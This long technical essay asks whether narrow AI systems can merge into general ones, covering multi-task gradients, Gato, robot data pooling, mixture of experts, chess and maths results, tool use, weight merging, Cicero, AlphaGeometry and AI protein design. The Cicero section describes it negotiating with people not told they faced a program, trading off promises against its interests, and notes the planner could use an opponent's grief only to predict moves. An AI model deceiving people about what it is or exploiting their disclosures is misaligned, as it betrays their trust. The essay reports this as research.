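A forum post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but objects to two of the ways people apply it. One objection is that a first step can contribute to later systems through the methods researchers learn from it, even if the system itself never becomes part of anything larger. DeepMind, for example, moved quickly from AlphaGo to MuZero, which learned to play several games without being given the rules.

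The reviewer also objects that GPT-3 was already partly general. On a scale where full general intelligence is 100%, the reviewer puts GPT-3 at 1% and chess at 0.001%. GPT-3 is closer to general intelligence in ratio terms, a factor of 100 away compared with 1,000 for chess, but closer to chess in percentage points, about 1 away compared with 99 for general intelligence. The figures are also guesses, so they don't settle which one GPT-3 is closer to.

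A better reply is that GPT-3's successors can answer questions about steaks, chess and tearful children, so the person who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was much closer to the truth than those who said the same about Deep Blue. This doesn't refute Mitchell's argument that impressive performance on one task does not show that a system is on the way to general ability. Her argument holds even if some impressive systems turn out to be on the way.

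The monkey comparison is limited because it relies on our already knowing that trees don't reach the moon. In 2021 nobody knew how capable language models would become. A useful early sign of progress toward a general system is whether it improves at tasks its developers didn't train it for, which Deep Blue never did, even as its chips got faster.

Mitchell's paper also cites a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling the part "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood something. Yudkowsky's test for Cyc is much the same. A box labelled "common sense" in a diagram of joined specialist systems should be tested the same way, as should Drexler's service for interpreting requests until someone has described how it would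 work.

### Are people general?

Some critics think the goal of general AI is confused. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and human intelligence is one peculiar mixture of them that evolved to keep us alive on this planet.

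Kelly also thought that no system could be the best at everything. He expected a mind that tried to do everything to be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately but none of them very well. He still predicted that developers would combine different kinds of thinking into complicated "societies of mind", Minsky's phrase. These combinations would beat people at many things, he wrote, but no single one would beat us at everything. He compared them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut any person, though no one machine can do everything physical better than an average human.

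Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, make a similar case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people seem general only because we judge generality by the tasks people can do. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers easily beat him.

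This example creates a problem for Kelly. If the best human is so far below what is possible, a machine could be better than us at everything even if trade-offs stop it from being the best possible system at everything. An all-purpose machine could be mediocre by the standards of chess engines and still beat Carlsen every time.

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose, for example, that a program sees two symbols, each 0 or 1, and has to predict a third. Of the eight possible sequences, the rule "repeat the last symbol" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule can do better than 50%.

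But in real life, not all sequences are equally likely. Most things stay the same from one moment to the next, so repeating the last symbol would be a good rule for predicting the colour of a chair, the position of a house or the name of a neighbour. Tasks that matter to people have a lot in common, and a system can exploit that without being good at every possible problem.

Their argument about limited resources has a similar weakness. If a system divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, each gets E/n, which approaches zero as n grows. This assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. But learning that solid objects can't pass through each other helps with packing a suitcase, parking a car and working out whether a box is in a playpen. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure,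 but warn that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. We need experiments to find out how often each happens, because it can't be derived from the theorem.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have rejected the claim that human intelligence isn't general. They argue that its proponents confuse general with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

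Both sides can be right, because they use different standards. People are very specialised relative to the full range of computable problems, but they are much more general than a chess engine, since the same person could have trained as a surgeon, a pilot or a translator. The contrast between narrow systems and general-purpose models only requires the second comparison.

If Kelly and Goldfeder's group are right, no fully general system is possible, so narrow systems could not merge into one. The merging claim would have to name the tasks that the combined system should do, and how well. Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose measuring how quickly a system learns new tasks. They favour building the best available specialists and connecting them where necessary, with the coordination "engineered rather than assumed". That supports joined specialists over shared training, but it doesn't support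 the idea that narrow systems will merge by themselves.

If human intelligence is a collection of specialities, then common sense, meaning knowledge of how people and objects behave and how restaurants work, is one of them. One of the connected systems would have to learn it. There is no reason to expect it to appear from connecting systems with other specialities, just as connecting chess engines would not produce a translator.

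## Does training one network on many tasks produce general ability?

Goldfeder and colleagues warned that tasks sharing a network may help each other or compete. Developers can tell which is happening by examining how training on each task changes the shared weights.

### Adding up the losses

For each task, developers choose a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. To train one network on several tasks, they usually add the losses together:

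L(θ) = c₁L₁(θ) + c₂L₂(θ) + …

θ stands for all the weights in the network, and each c sets how much a task counts. The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, so that the total loss falls.

Suppose a tiny network has two weights and two tasks, captioning photographs and playing chess, which count equally. At some point in training the gradients are:

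- captions: (−3, 1)
- chess: (2, 0)

Raising the first weight would reduce the caption loss but increase the chess loss. The gradients add up to (−1, 1), so a step of size 0.01 changes the weights by (+0.01, −0.01). The caption loss falls by 0.04, since −3 × 0.01 + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.04, while the chess loss rises by 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. A step on chess alone would have cut the chess loss by 0.04. If this keeps happening, the network ends up worse at chess than one trained only on chess, which is called negative transfer.

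Counting the chess loss twice only reverses the problem, because the caption loss then rises by 0.02 and the chess loss falls by 0.02. If the chess gradient had been (−2, 0), both tasks would have pushed the first weight in the same direction. Training on both would then have lowered the caption loss by 0.16 and the chess loss by 0.10, compared with 0.10 and 0.04 from training on each task alone.

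Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if they point away from each other, which means that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives a negative total. Here it is −3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = −6. Their remedy is to remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

new g₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

This turns the caption gradient into (0, 1) and the chess gradient into (0.2, 0.6). After a step of the same size, the caption loss falls by 0.01 and the chess loss by 0.004. Both tasks now improve, but the total loss falls by only 0.014, compared with 0.02 before.

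This is why Yu and colleagues expect conflict to be harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the slopes change quickly. A step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other task more. Their method raised performance by more than 30 percentage points on a set of difficult control tasks. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that the method works well only if the tasks come up in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

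### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

DeepMind's Gato was the best-known attempt to train one network on very different tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes training it to play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, all with the same 1.2 billion weights.

They did this by turning everything into tokens, the numbered units that a language model reads and writes:

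- Each piece of a word became a number from 0 to 31,999.
- Each image became a row of squares, 16 by 16 pixels each.
- Each button press became a number from 0 to 1,023.
- Each continuous value, such as the force on a robot's joint, became one of 1,024 levels, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.

Gato represented each moment in an Atari game as a sequence of image squares, a separator and a button number. It learned to predict the next token, but only when that token was text or an action. To play, it predicted a button number, ordinary software sent that input to the game, and the new screen was added to the end of the sequence.

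Most of Gato's training data came from specialists. For each simulated task, the researchers recorded a program that had learned only that task, then trained Gato to imitate the recordings. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored at least 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That was impressive breadth for one network in 2022, but the tasks were less varied than one might expect from 604, because 254 of them came from DeepMind Lab, a single simulated 3D world.

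The fact that one network can do many tasks doesn't show that learning some helped it with others, and the other tasks apparently didn't help Gato play Atari. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. Atari made up less than a tenth of Gato's training data, so the Atari-only network may have done better because it had more training on Atari, not because the other tasks interfered.

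The researchers tested transfer more directly by leaving four tasks out of training, then giving a smaller version of Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each.

| New task | What earlier training did |
| --- | --- |
| Swinging a pole upright | Training on everything worked best. Images and text alone gave no benefit. |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot | Training on everything worked best. Images and text alone made it worse. |
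| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Training on that world alone was nearly enough for a perfect score. Images and text also helped. |
| Boxing on Atari | Nothing helped. A network with no earlier training seemed to do best. |

The clearest success was with a real robot arm. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green it succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on those demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But the two stacking tasks are very similar, so this is weak evidence that training on captions or Atari games helped. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) also concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one network across tasks. Reed and colleagues had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. Larger versions did consistently better in their tests, so they could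 reasonably hope that a still larger one would improve further.

### Robots that learn from other robots

A year later, researchers got better evidence of transfer by combining tasks that had more in common. In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They used data from nine robot arms to train two shared models, RT-1-X with 35 million weights and RT-2-X with 55 billion.

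In five labs that had little data of their own, the small shared model succeeded 50% more often on average than the labs' own methods, and it beat them in four of the five. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the small shared model did worse than the same network trained on that robot alone:

| Robot | RT-1, trained on this robot's data | RT-1-X, small and shared | RT-2-X, large and shared |
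| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The researchers think the small network performed worse because it lacked the capacity for so much varied data. RT-2-X regained the lost performance, but it was over a thousand times larger and had also learned from images and text on the web, so its results don't show that the other robots' data helped.

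A further experiment does show that one robot can gain skills from another's recordings. The researchers asked Google's robot to perform skills that appeared only in recordings of the WidowX arm. A 55-billion-weight model trained without the other robots' data succeeded 27.3% of the time. Adding that data raised its success rate to 75.8%, but only to 42.8% when the researchers left out the WidowX recordings. On unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, however, the pooled data made almost no difference (62% without it and 61% with it). The researchers had no rule for predicting when one robot's data would help another, and they did not test a robot that was missing from the training data.

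Training on text and images from the web mattered even more. A model with 5 billion weights scored 48.7% on the skills test when it had first learned from the web, but 0% when it started from random weights and learned only from robot data.

Later work took the same approach. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that started as a language model with image input and then learned to handle objects, play games and operate apps. In simulated homes it had never seen, it succeeded in picking up objects 83% of the time and beat a specialist that had trained with perfect information about the simulation. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the 2025 model that tidied unfamiliar homes, learned from web data and from several kinds of robot. When the company left out the other robots' data, π0.5 did worse in new homes. Without the web data, it did worse mainly with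 kinds of object missing from the robot recordings.

### Why predicting text teaches everyday facts

Web text is so useful because predicting it amounts to a huge number of tasks at once. Consider what a model has to do to predict the last word of each of these:

- "The French word for cheese is *fromage*." (translation)
- "Three boxes of a dozen eggs make thirty-six." (arithmetic)
- "The soup was cold and the waiter rude. I'd never go back." (judging an opinion)

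These tasks share one loss, and nobody labels them as separate. For each token, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. How much a task counts in the total therefore depends on how often people write text that requires it.

Predicting some words depends on everyday facts. In the sentence "Ana left the ice cream in the car on a hot afternoon, and when she came back it had melted", grammar allows hundreds of words after "it had", including "vanished", "frozen" and "exploded". "Melted" is likely because ice cream melts when it is warm and a parked car gets hot in the sun. A model that gives "melted" a probability of 2% has a loss of 3.9 on that word (using natural logarithms), and one that gives it 80% has a loss of 0.2. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss, which raises the probability it gives to "melted".

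A model could get this sentence right by associating "melted" with "ice cream". But people also write sentences like "Ana left the ice cream in the car on a freezing night, and in the morning it was still solid." Suppose that model gives the right word a probability of 90% in the first sentence and 5% in the second. Its average loss is about 1.6. A model that takes the temperature into account and gives the right word 80% in both has an average loss of about 0.2. No single sentence is enough to make a model learn the fact, but over millions of varied sentences about heat, food and cars, a model that uses the fact keeps getting a lower loss than one that relies on the association.

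Unlike AlphaZero's training, Gato's included text and captions, which could have taught it such facts. But they made up only about 15% of the data, and Gato was a small model.

The same reasoning explains why the knowledge is uneven. A fact that people rarely need to mention, such as that a car has to be present to be washed, affects few words and so has little effect on the total loss. A model may also learn a shortcut that works well enough on typical text, just as image classifiers learned to recognise elephants by their skin texture.

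Training one network on many tasks differs from what people usually mean by merging narrow systems. A language model's abilities developed together in one set of weights, so its developers didn't have to join a finished translator, a calculator and a restaurant program or make them work together. Even Gato, which learned from recordings of specialist systems, contained none of their weights. The success of language models is therefore good evidence for shared training, but very little evidence about whether finished specialists can combine.

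### The "experts" inside a language model

Many large language models use a design called mixture of experts. Despite the name, developers usually don't build these models by assembling specialists in subjects such as law or medicine.

In an ordinary language model, every token passes through the same block of weights in each layer. In a mixture of experts, the layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router gives each one a score for the current token. Only the experts with the highest scores run. In an example from *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), the router sends the word "We" to experts 1 and 3. If their scores are 0.7 and 0.3, the layer's output is

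0.7 × E₁(x) + 0.3 × E₃(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point. The main advantage is that the model can have far more weights without using all of them on every token, which saves computing time.

The experts normally start with random weights and learn together with the router, from the same text and the same loss, without being assigned subjects. They divide up the work to some extent, but researchers disagree about how much. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026), a survey, notes that the developers of the open model OLMoE reported strong specialisation. In *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026), by contrast, experts trained in the ordinary way handled a similar mixture of subjects, and specialised only when the researchers added a training method that pushed them apart.

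*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) may partly explain the disagreement. It found that texts on the same subject relied on much more similar sets of units inside the experts than texts on different subjects did, even for words that all the subjects shared. Yet the experts containing these units served several subjects. Some of the specialisation is therefore in individual units rather than whole experts, and a search for "the law expert" would miss it.

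### Olympiad mathematics: the generalists took over

In mathematics, general-purpose models caught up within a year with systems built only for that subject. This is what should happen if training one network on many tasks can replace building specialised systems.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in the formal language Lean, solved three of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

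In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit.

School contests have since become too easy to distinguish the best models. In May 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen 3.7 Max at 97.1% on that February's HMMT, a difficult contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

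General-purpose models replaced the specialists at olympiad problems, but breadth was not the only reason. DeepMind gave Gemini selected good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems, and reasoning models get a lot of practice at mathematics. The specialist AlphaProof was also not completely narrow, because it started from a language model. The fairest conclusion is that a broad model with intensive training in mathematics beat a system that could do only mathematics. Mathematics is a favourable case because people write it in words and symbols, and a proof or an answer is often easy to check.

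### Chess: the specialists are still far ahead

Chess is also easy to check, and books and websites are full of it, but general-purpose models remain much weaker than chess engines.

In 2024 most language models could barely compete at chess with a program that chose legal moves at random, according to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*. They tried to make illegal moves or failed to win from winning positions. By December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) had found one model, OpenAI's o3, that played better than the average Chess.com user.

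Players' strength is measured in Elo points. A player who is D points ahead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points therefore gives about 91%. Ratings from different groups of opponents aren't comparable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows how much this matters. In spring 2026 it had 1415 on Kaggle's Game Arena, as Doroshenko reported, 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard (just behind GPT-5.5, with 1532), and 1869 on a third list, the AI Chess Leaderboard.

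The best comparison puts language models, an engine's network and people on one chess rating scale. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, estimated each language model's rating from 32 games against engines of different strengths. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives the rating for Leela, the network from a leading open-source engine.

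| Player | Rating on the Lichess scale |
| --- | --- |
| Leela's network, without search | 2987 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |

By the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro should score about one point in 90 games against Leela's network. A full engine also uses search, which makes it stronger still. *Deep Research Report* (2026), on a personal website, gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653, though on a scale for games between engines. These comparisons don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well play better, but matching Stockfish would take an enormous improvement.

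The models are also weak at finding a single best move. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that its staff generated with an engine, so the answers can't be in any chess book. When the benchmark launched in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced human players tried about 20 puzzles each and solved between 40% and 75%.

This type of network can play chess well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained one with the same design as Meta's Llama language models specifically on chess, and estimated its rating at 2630. Developers could probably make a general-purpose model much stronger at chess by giving it that much chess training, but they have little reason to, because the chess program Stockfish is free and runs on a phone.

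So generalists don't automatically replace specialists, even when a generalist's training data covers the subject well. A general-purpose model has the advantage when a task requires knowledge from many areas or the request is ambiguous, while a specialist has the advantage when the task never changes, it can practise easily and small improvements in skill matter.

A chess player who wants to know why a move is good may need both a chess network and a language model. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen built QUEEN by connecting the network from the chess program Leela to a small language model. They first trained the connections between the two networks on questions such as which pieces stand on a particular column, keeping nearly all the weights in both networks fixed. They then trained QUEEN in seven rounds on explanations that combined its analyses of several possible moves. Its rating rose from 1782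 to 2697, almost as high as the median grandmaster's.

Unlike the experts in a mixture of experts, Leela's network was a finished specialist from outside. It was essential, because an early version of QUEEN that got a written list of the pieces instead lost all 32 of its games. The 514 in Novaknown's headline is that early version's rating, so it is fairer to compare it with 1782 than with 2697. Even after all this training, QUEEN played almost 300 points below Leela's network alone. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the explanations, QUEEN scored 2.8 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts, compared with 3.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol itself. A model may favour its own writing, but QUEEN's creators agree that QUEEN sometimes describes tactics that aren't on the board.

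## Does connecting separate systems produce more than its parts?

Building QUEEN required training new connections between the chess network and the language model. Developers usually prefer to leave finished systems unchanged and connect them from outside, either by running them in a fixed order or by letting a language model choose which one to use. They can also add the weights of several networks, but only under strict conditions.

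### Fixed pipelines

In a fixed pipeline, developers decide in advance which system runs when, and each system's output becomes the next one's input. A simple speech translator has three steps:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into English text.
2. A translation program turns the English text into French.
3. A speech synthesiser reads the French aloud.

A speech translation system made from a recogniser, a translator and a synthesiser can do something that none of its parts can, and the parts need nothing in common except a text format. But each part receives only the previous part's output. If somebody says "The ship leaves at nine", the recogniser might give "sheep" a probability of 55% and "ship" 45%. It then passes on "sheep", which the translator correctly translates as *mouton* and the synthesiser pronounces perfectly. Neither the translator nor the synthesiser has access to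 the original sound or the recogniser's probabilities.

The developers could make the recogniser pass on both versions with their probabilities. The translator would then need to use the knowledge that ships are more likely than sheep to have a timetable, or at least statistics about which words go together. So this repair needs something like common sense in one of the parts.

Biologists also use pipelines of specialised models to design proteins. One model proposes a shape, another finds a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, and a third predicts whether the sequence will fold that way. A biologist picks the target and decides which results are worth testing.

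### Tool use

In tool use, a language model decides during the task whether to call another system, which one to call and what to send it. Toolformer, which Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta published in 2023, was an early model that learned to do this largely from its own attempts:

1. The model inserted possible calls to tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, into ordinary text.
2. Software ran the calls and collected the results.
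3. The researchers kept a call only if its result made the words after it easier to predict.
4. They trained the model on the text with the remaining calls.

The test in step 3 was roughly

loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ a fixed threshold

In the sentence "The 23 crates hold 48 jars each, so there are 1,104 jars," a model might give "1,104" a probability of 3%, a loss of 3.5. If a calculator's answer raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.1, and Toolformer keeps the calculator call in its training text. Nobody had to label the places where a calculator would help. But Toolformer could not use one tool's output as another tool's input.

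Researchers at Zhejiang University and Microsoft built HuggingGPT in 2023 to connect ChatGPT with specialised models. ChatGPT split a request into tasks and picked a model for each by reading the descriptions on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Software ran the chosen models, and ChatGPT wrote an answer from their results. If a user asked for a spoken count of the boats in a photograph, ChatGPT could call an object detector and then a speech model. ChatGPT received only text, so it could not detect the error if the object detector missed a boat.

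Current agents have more ways to recover. Many can look at the photograph themselves, read an error message and try another tool, or write a short program when no suitable tool exists.

### Weight merging

Weight merging combines the networks themselves. Developers make several copies of one trained model and fine-tune each copy, which means training it a little further on a particular task. If θ₀ is the list of original weights, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two fine-tuned copies, the merged model is

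θ = θ₀ + λ[(θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₀)]

Each inner bracket is the change that fine-tuning made, and λ sets how strongly to apply the total. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues described the method in 2022 and called these changes task vectors.

Suppose a tiny model has the weights (1.0, 2.0, 0.5). Fine-tuning on French gives one copy (1.2, 2.0, 0.4), a change of (0.2, 0, −0.1). Fine-tuning on medicine gives another copy (1.0, 1.7, 0.5), a change of (0, −0.3, 0). Merging them with λ = 1 gives (1.2, 1.7, 0.4), which keeps both changes in full. If fine-tuning on medicine had also lowered the first weight by 0.2, the two changes to that weight would have cancelled out. The same sort of conflict can arise when developers train one network on several tasks, but no further training follows this merge to repair it.

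The method works only if a given weight has much the same function in every copy. Fine-tuned copies usually meet this condition because they started from the same model and their weights changed little. A chess engine and an image classifier don't meet it. Much of an engine such as Stockfish is ordinary search code, which has no weights to add. AlphaZero's chess network has weights, but their number and arrangement differ from those of a typical classifier, and the two networks share no starting weights θ₀ from which to measure a change.

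Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when they have the same size and design. Suppose each has one unit that detects fur and one that detects wheels, but in the opposite order. Averaging their weights produces two identical units that each respond a little to both fur and wheels, so the merged network can no longer tell a cat from a car. Researchers can sometimes reorder the units to match before averaging, but that doesn't help if one network detects fur and the other detects threats to a king in chess.

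### Cicero: a planner and a language model

Cicero, a program from Meta, combined a language model with a planner to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each command a European power and compete for territories called supply centres. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at once. One player's army can support another's, so players need allies, but no rule forces them to keep their promises.

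Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how the parts work together:

1. A model trained on human games predicts everyone's moves from the board and the messages so far.
2. The planner adjusts the predictions for what would benefit each player, and chooses Cicero's own moves.
3. It passes the language model an "intent", which lists the moves Cicero plans and the moves it wants from the other player.
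4. The language model writes a message to match.
5. Filters remove messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

Cicero repeats the planning whenever it sends or receives a message, so information passes in both directions. In step 2, each round of the calculation gives an action a a probability proportional to

τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is how likely a human player would be to choose the action after those messages, Q(a) is how much the action is worth to that player, and λ (not the λ used in weight merging) sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose England has promised to withdraw, so τ is 80% for withdrawing and 20% for attacking. Attacking is worth 0.5 to England, and withdrawing is worth 0.3. If λ is 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance of withdrawal. If λ is 0.1, England's interests count for more and the chance drops to 35%.

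In one test position, Cicero, playing France, had offered England a truce. If England agreed, Cicero withdrew its fleet. If England sent a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack and attacked first. If England agreed on condition that Cicero also move its armies away from the coast, Cicero withdrew the fleet but left the armies in place, because moving them would have left it too exposed.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 against 82 opponents, who were not told that they were playing a program. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

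The language model was much weaker without the other parts. Experts rated messages for 126 situations, before any filtering:

| What the language model received | Fitted the board | Fitted the plan | High quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The planner depended less on the other components. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested a closely related program in a version of the game without messages. Two variants of that program came first and third in the ratings after 200 games involving 62 people.

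Later experiments suggest that most of Cicero's strength came from planning. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained only about 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages from old games, and the true effect may have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Against people, Cicero won 20 of 24 games, but its suggestions changed a human player's plans only 10.9% of the time, while suggestions from other people changed them 21.1% of the time.

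The games between copies probably understate the value of conversation, because copies of one program already predict each other fairly well, whereas a human player might attack a neighbour who never replies. The players in the 24 games also knew they faced a program, which may have made them harder to persuade. Still, the joined system's clearest gain was that it could play an ordinary game of Diplomacy, which neither part could do alone because the language model could not plan a campaign and the planner could not reply to messages.

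None of this extended beyond the game. An intent is a list of moves on a map, so the planner could not help with a dinner party. The language model was trained on internet text and could produce small talk, but Cicero's software discouraged off-topic messages. If an opponent had written that her father had just died, the planner could have used this only to predict her moves. Bakhtin and colleagues note that even within a game, Cicero did not account for how its messages might affect a relationship later on.

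### AlphaGeometry: suggestions and deductions

AlphaGeometry is a stronger example of a combined system that outperforms its parts. It joins a small language model to a symbolic deduction engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra to a list of known facts (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*).

The engine begins by deducing everything it can. If it has not reached the conclusion, the language model adds something to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again. Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can now deduce that BD = DC, that triangles ABD and ACD have three matching sides, and that the angles at B and C are therefore equal.

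Suggesting a point is the difficult part, because there are infinitely many to choose from. To train the language model, the researchers had the engine generate 100 million theorems and proofs from random diagrams. About nine million of the proofs needed an extra point or line, and the researchers trained the model further on those.

They tested several combinations on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

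| System | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with handwritten rules for suggestions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The language model only proposes additions to the diagram and proves nothing by itself. It helped the engine solve 11 more problems, while GPT-4, a far broader model, helped it solve only one more. Part of the reason is that AlphaGeometry's model was trained on the engine's own proofs, so it could learn what kind of suggestion the engine could use. Without the initial training on all 100 million proofs, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25. The large gain therefore came from a model that the researchers built to work with this engine, rather than from connecting two specialised systems that already existed.

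Connecting separate systems did not make AlphaGeometry broader. It accepts problems only in a special language for classical geometry, which cannot represent everyday objects, people or ordinary text. The language also leaves out a quarter of the olympiad's geometry problems, even when combinatorial ones are not counted.

### Designing proteins

Both parts of AlphaGeometry were narrow, whereas the protein experiments of 2026 joined specialised systems to general-purpose models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, reports laboratory evidence that proteins based on the models' designs bound to all five targets. A protein that binds to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug.

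According to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of the targets and designed the shapes of small proteins to fit them. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 candidates tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The specialised shape-design model RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original paper, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from separate experiments.

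GPT-6.2 supplied the general judgement. For one target, a receptor called IL-7Rα, it proposed two ways the proteins might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those interactions. The specialised systems could fill in a sequence or rank a candidate, but they could not choose an approach from a written request. GPT-6.2 had this ability before anyone connected it to them.

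The specialised systems may not be needed for long. In a second experiment, the GPT-6 models redesigned sequences themselves, and 128 of 182 new versions of small antibodies bound to their targets. This task was easier because the original antibodies already bound. On a computer test of shape design, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2.

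Anthropic had described a different arrangement in August, in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview chose which existing protein models to install and ran them. Two outside laboratories found that 354 of 1,320 designs (about 27%) bound to their targets, with successes on 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. Biologists already used these specialised, openly available models, and Claude did much of the work of the person who would normally run them. The OpenAI and Anthropic projects used different targets and methods, so we can't tell from them whether Claude's approach was better than OpenAI's.

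### Errors at the hand-offs

Each connection can also introduce errors. Small error rates compound, as they do in a long job done by one agent. If errors are independent, a chain of ten steps that each succeed 98% of the time succeeds only about 82% of the time. Without checks, the only way to make the pipeline more reliable is to improve its parts.

Checking each step can raise the overall success rate. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step, never rejects correct work and allows one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 0.996, and all ten succeed about 96% of the time.

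This helps explain why AlphaGeometry worked so well. A bad suggestion from its language model wastes some time but cannot make a proof wrong, because its geometry engine deduces every step from the rules. Cicero had no such guarantee. Its filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a small test, and some errors reached other players. The checks available in most everyday work are more like Cicero's filters than a geometry engine, since no fixed set of rules can verify, for example, that a dinner invitation is tactful.

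### When nine agents check less than one

General-purpose models can check each other's work, but connecting them doesn't ensure that they do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. All nine agents were copies of the same Claude model, so their skills were identical and any difference came from how the researchers organised them. The researchers repeated the experiment with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

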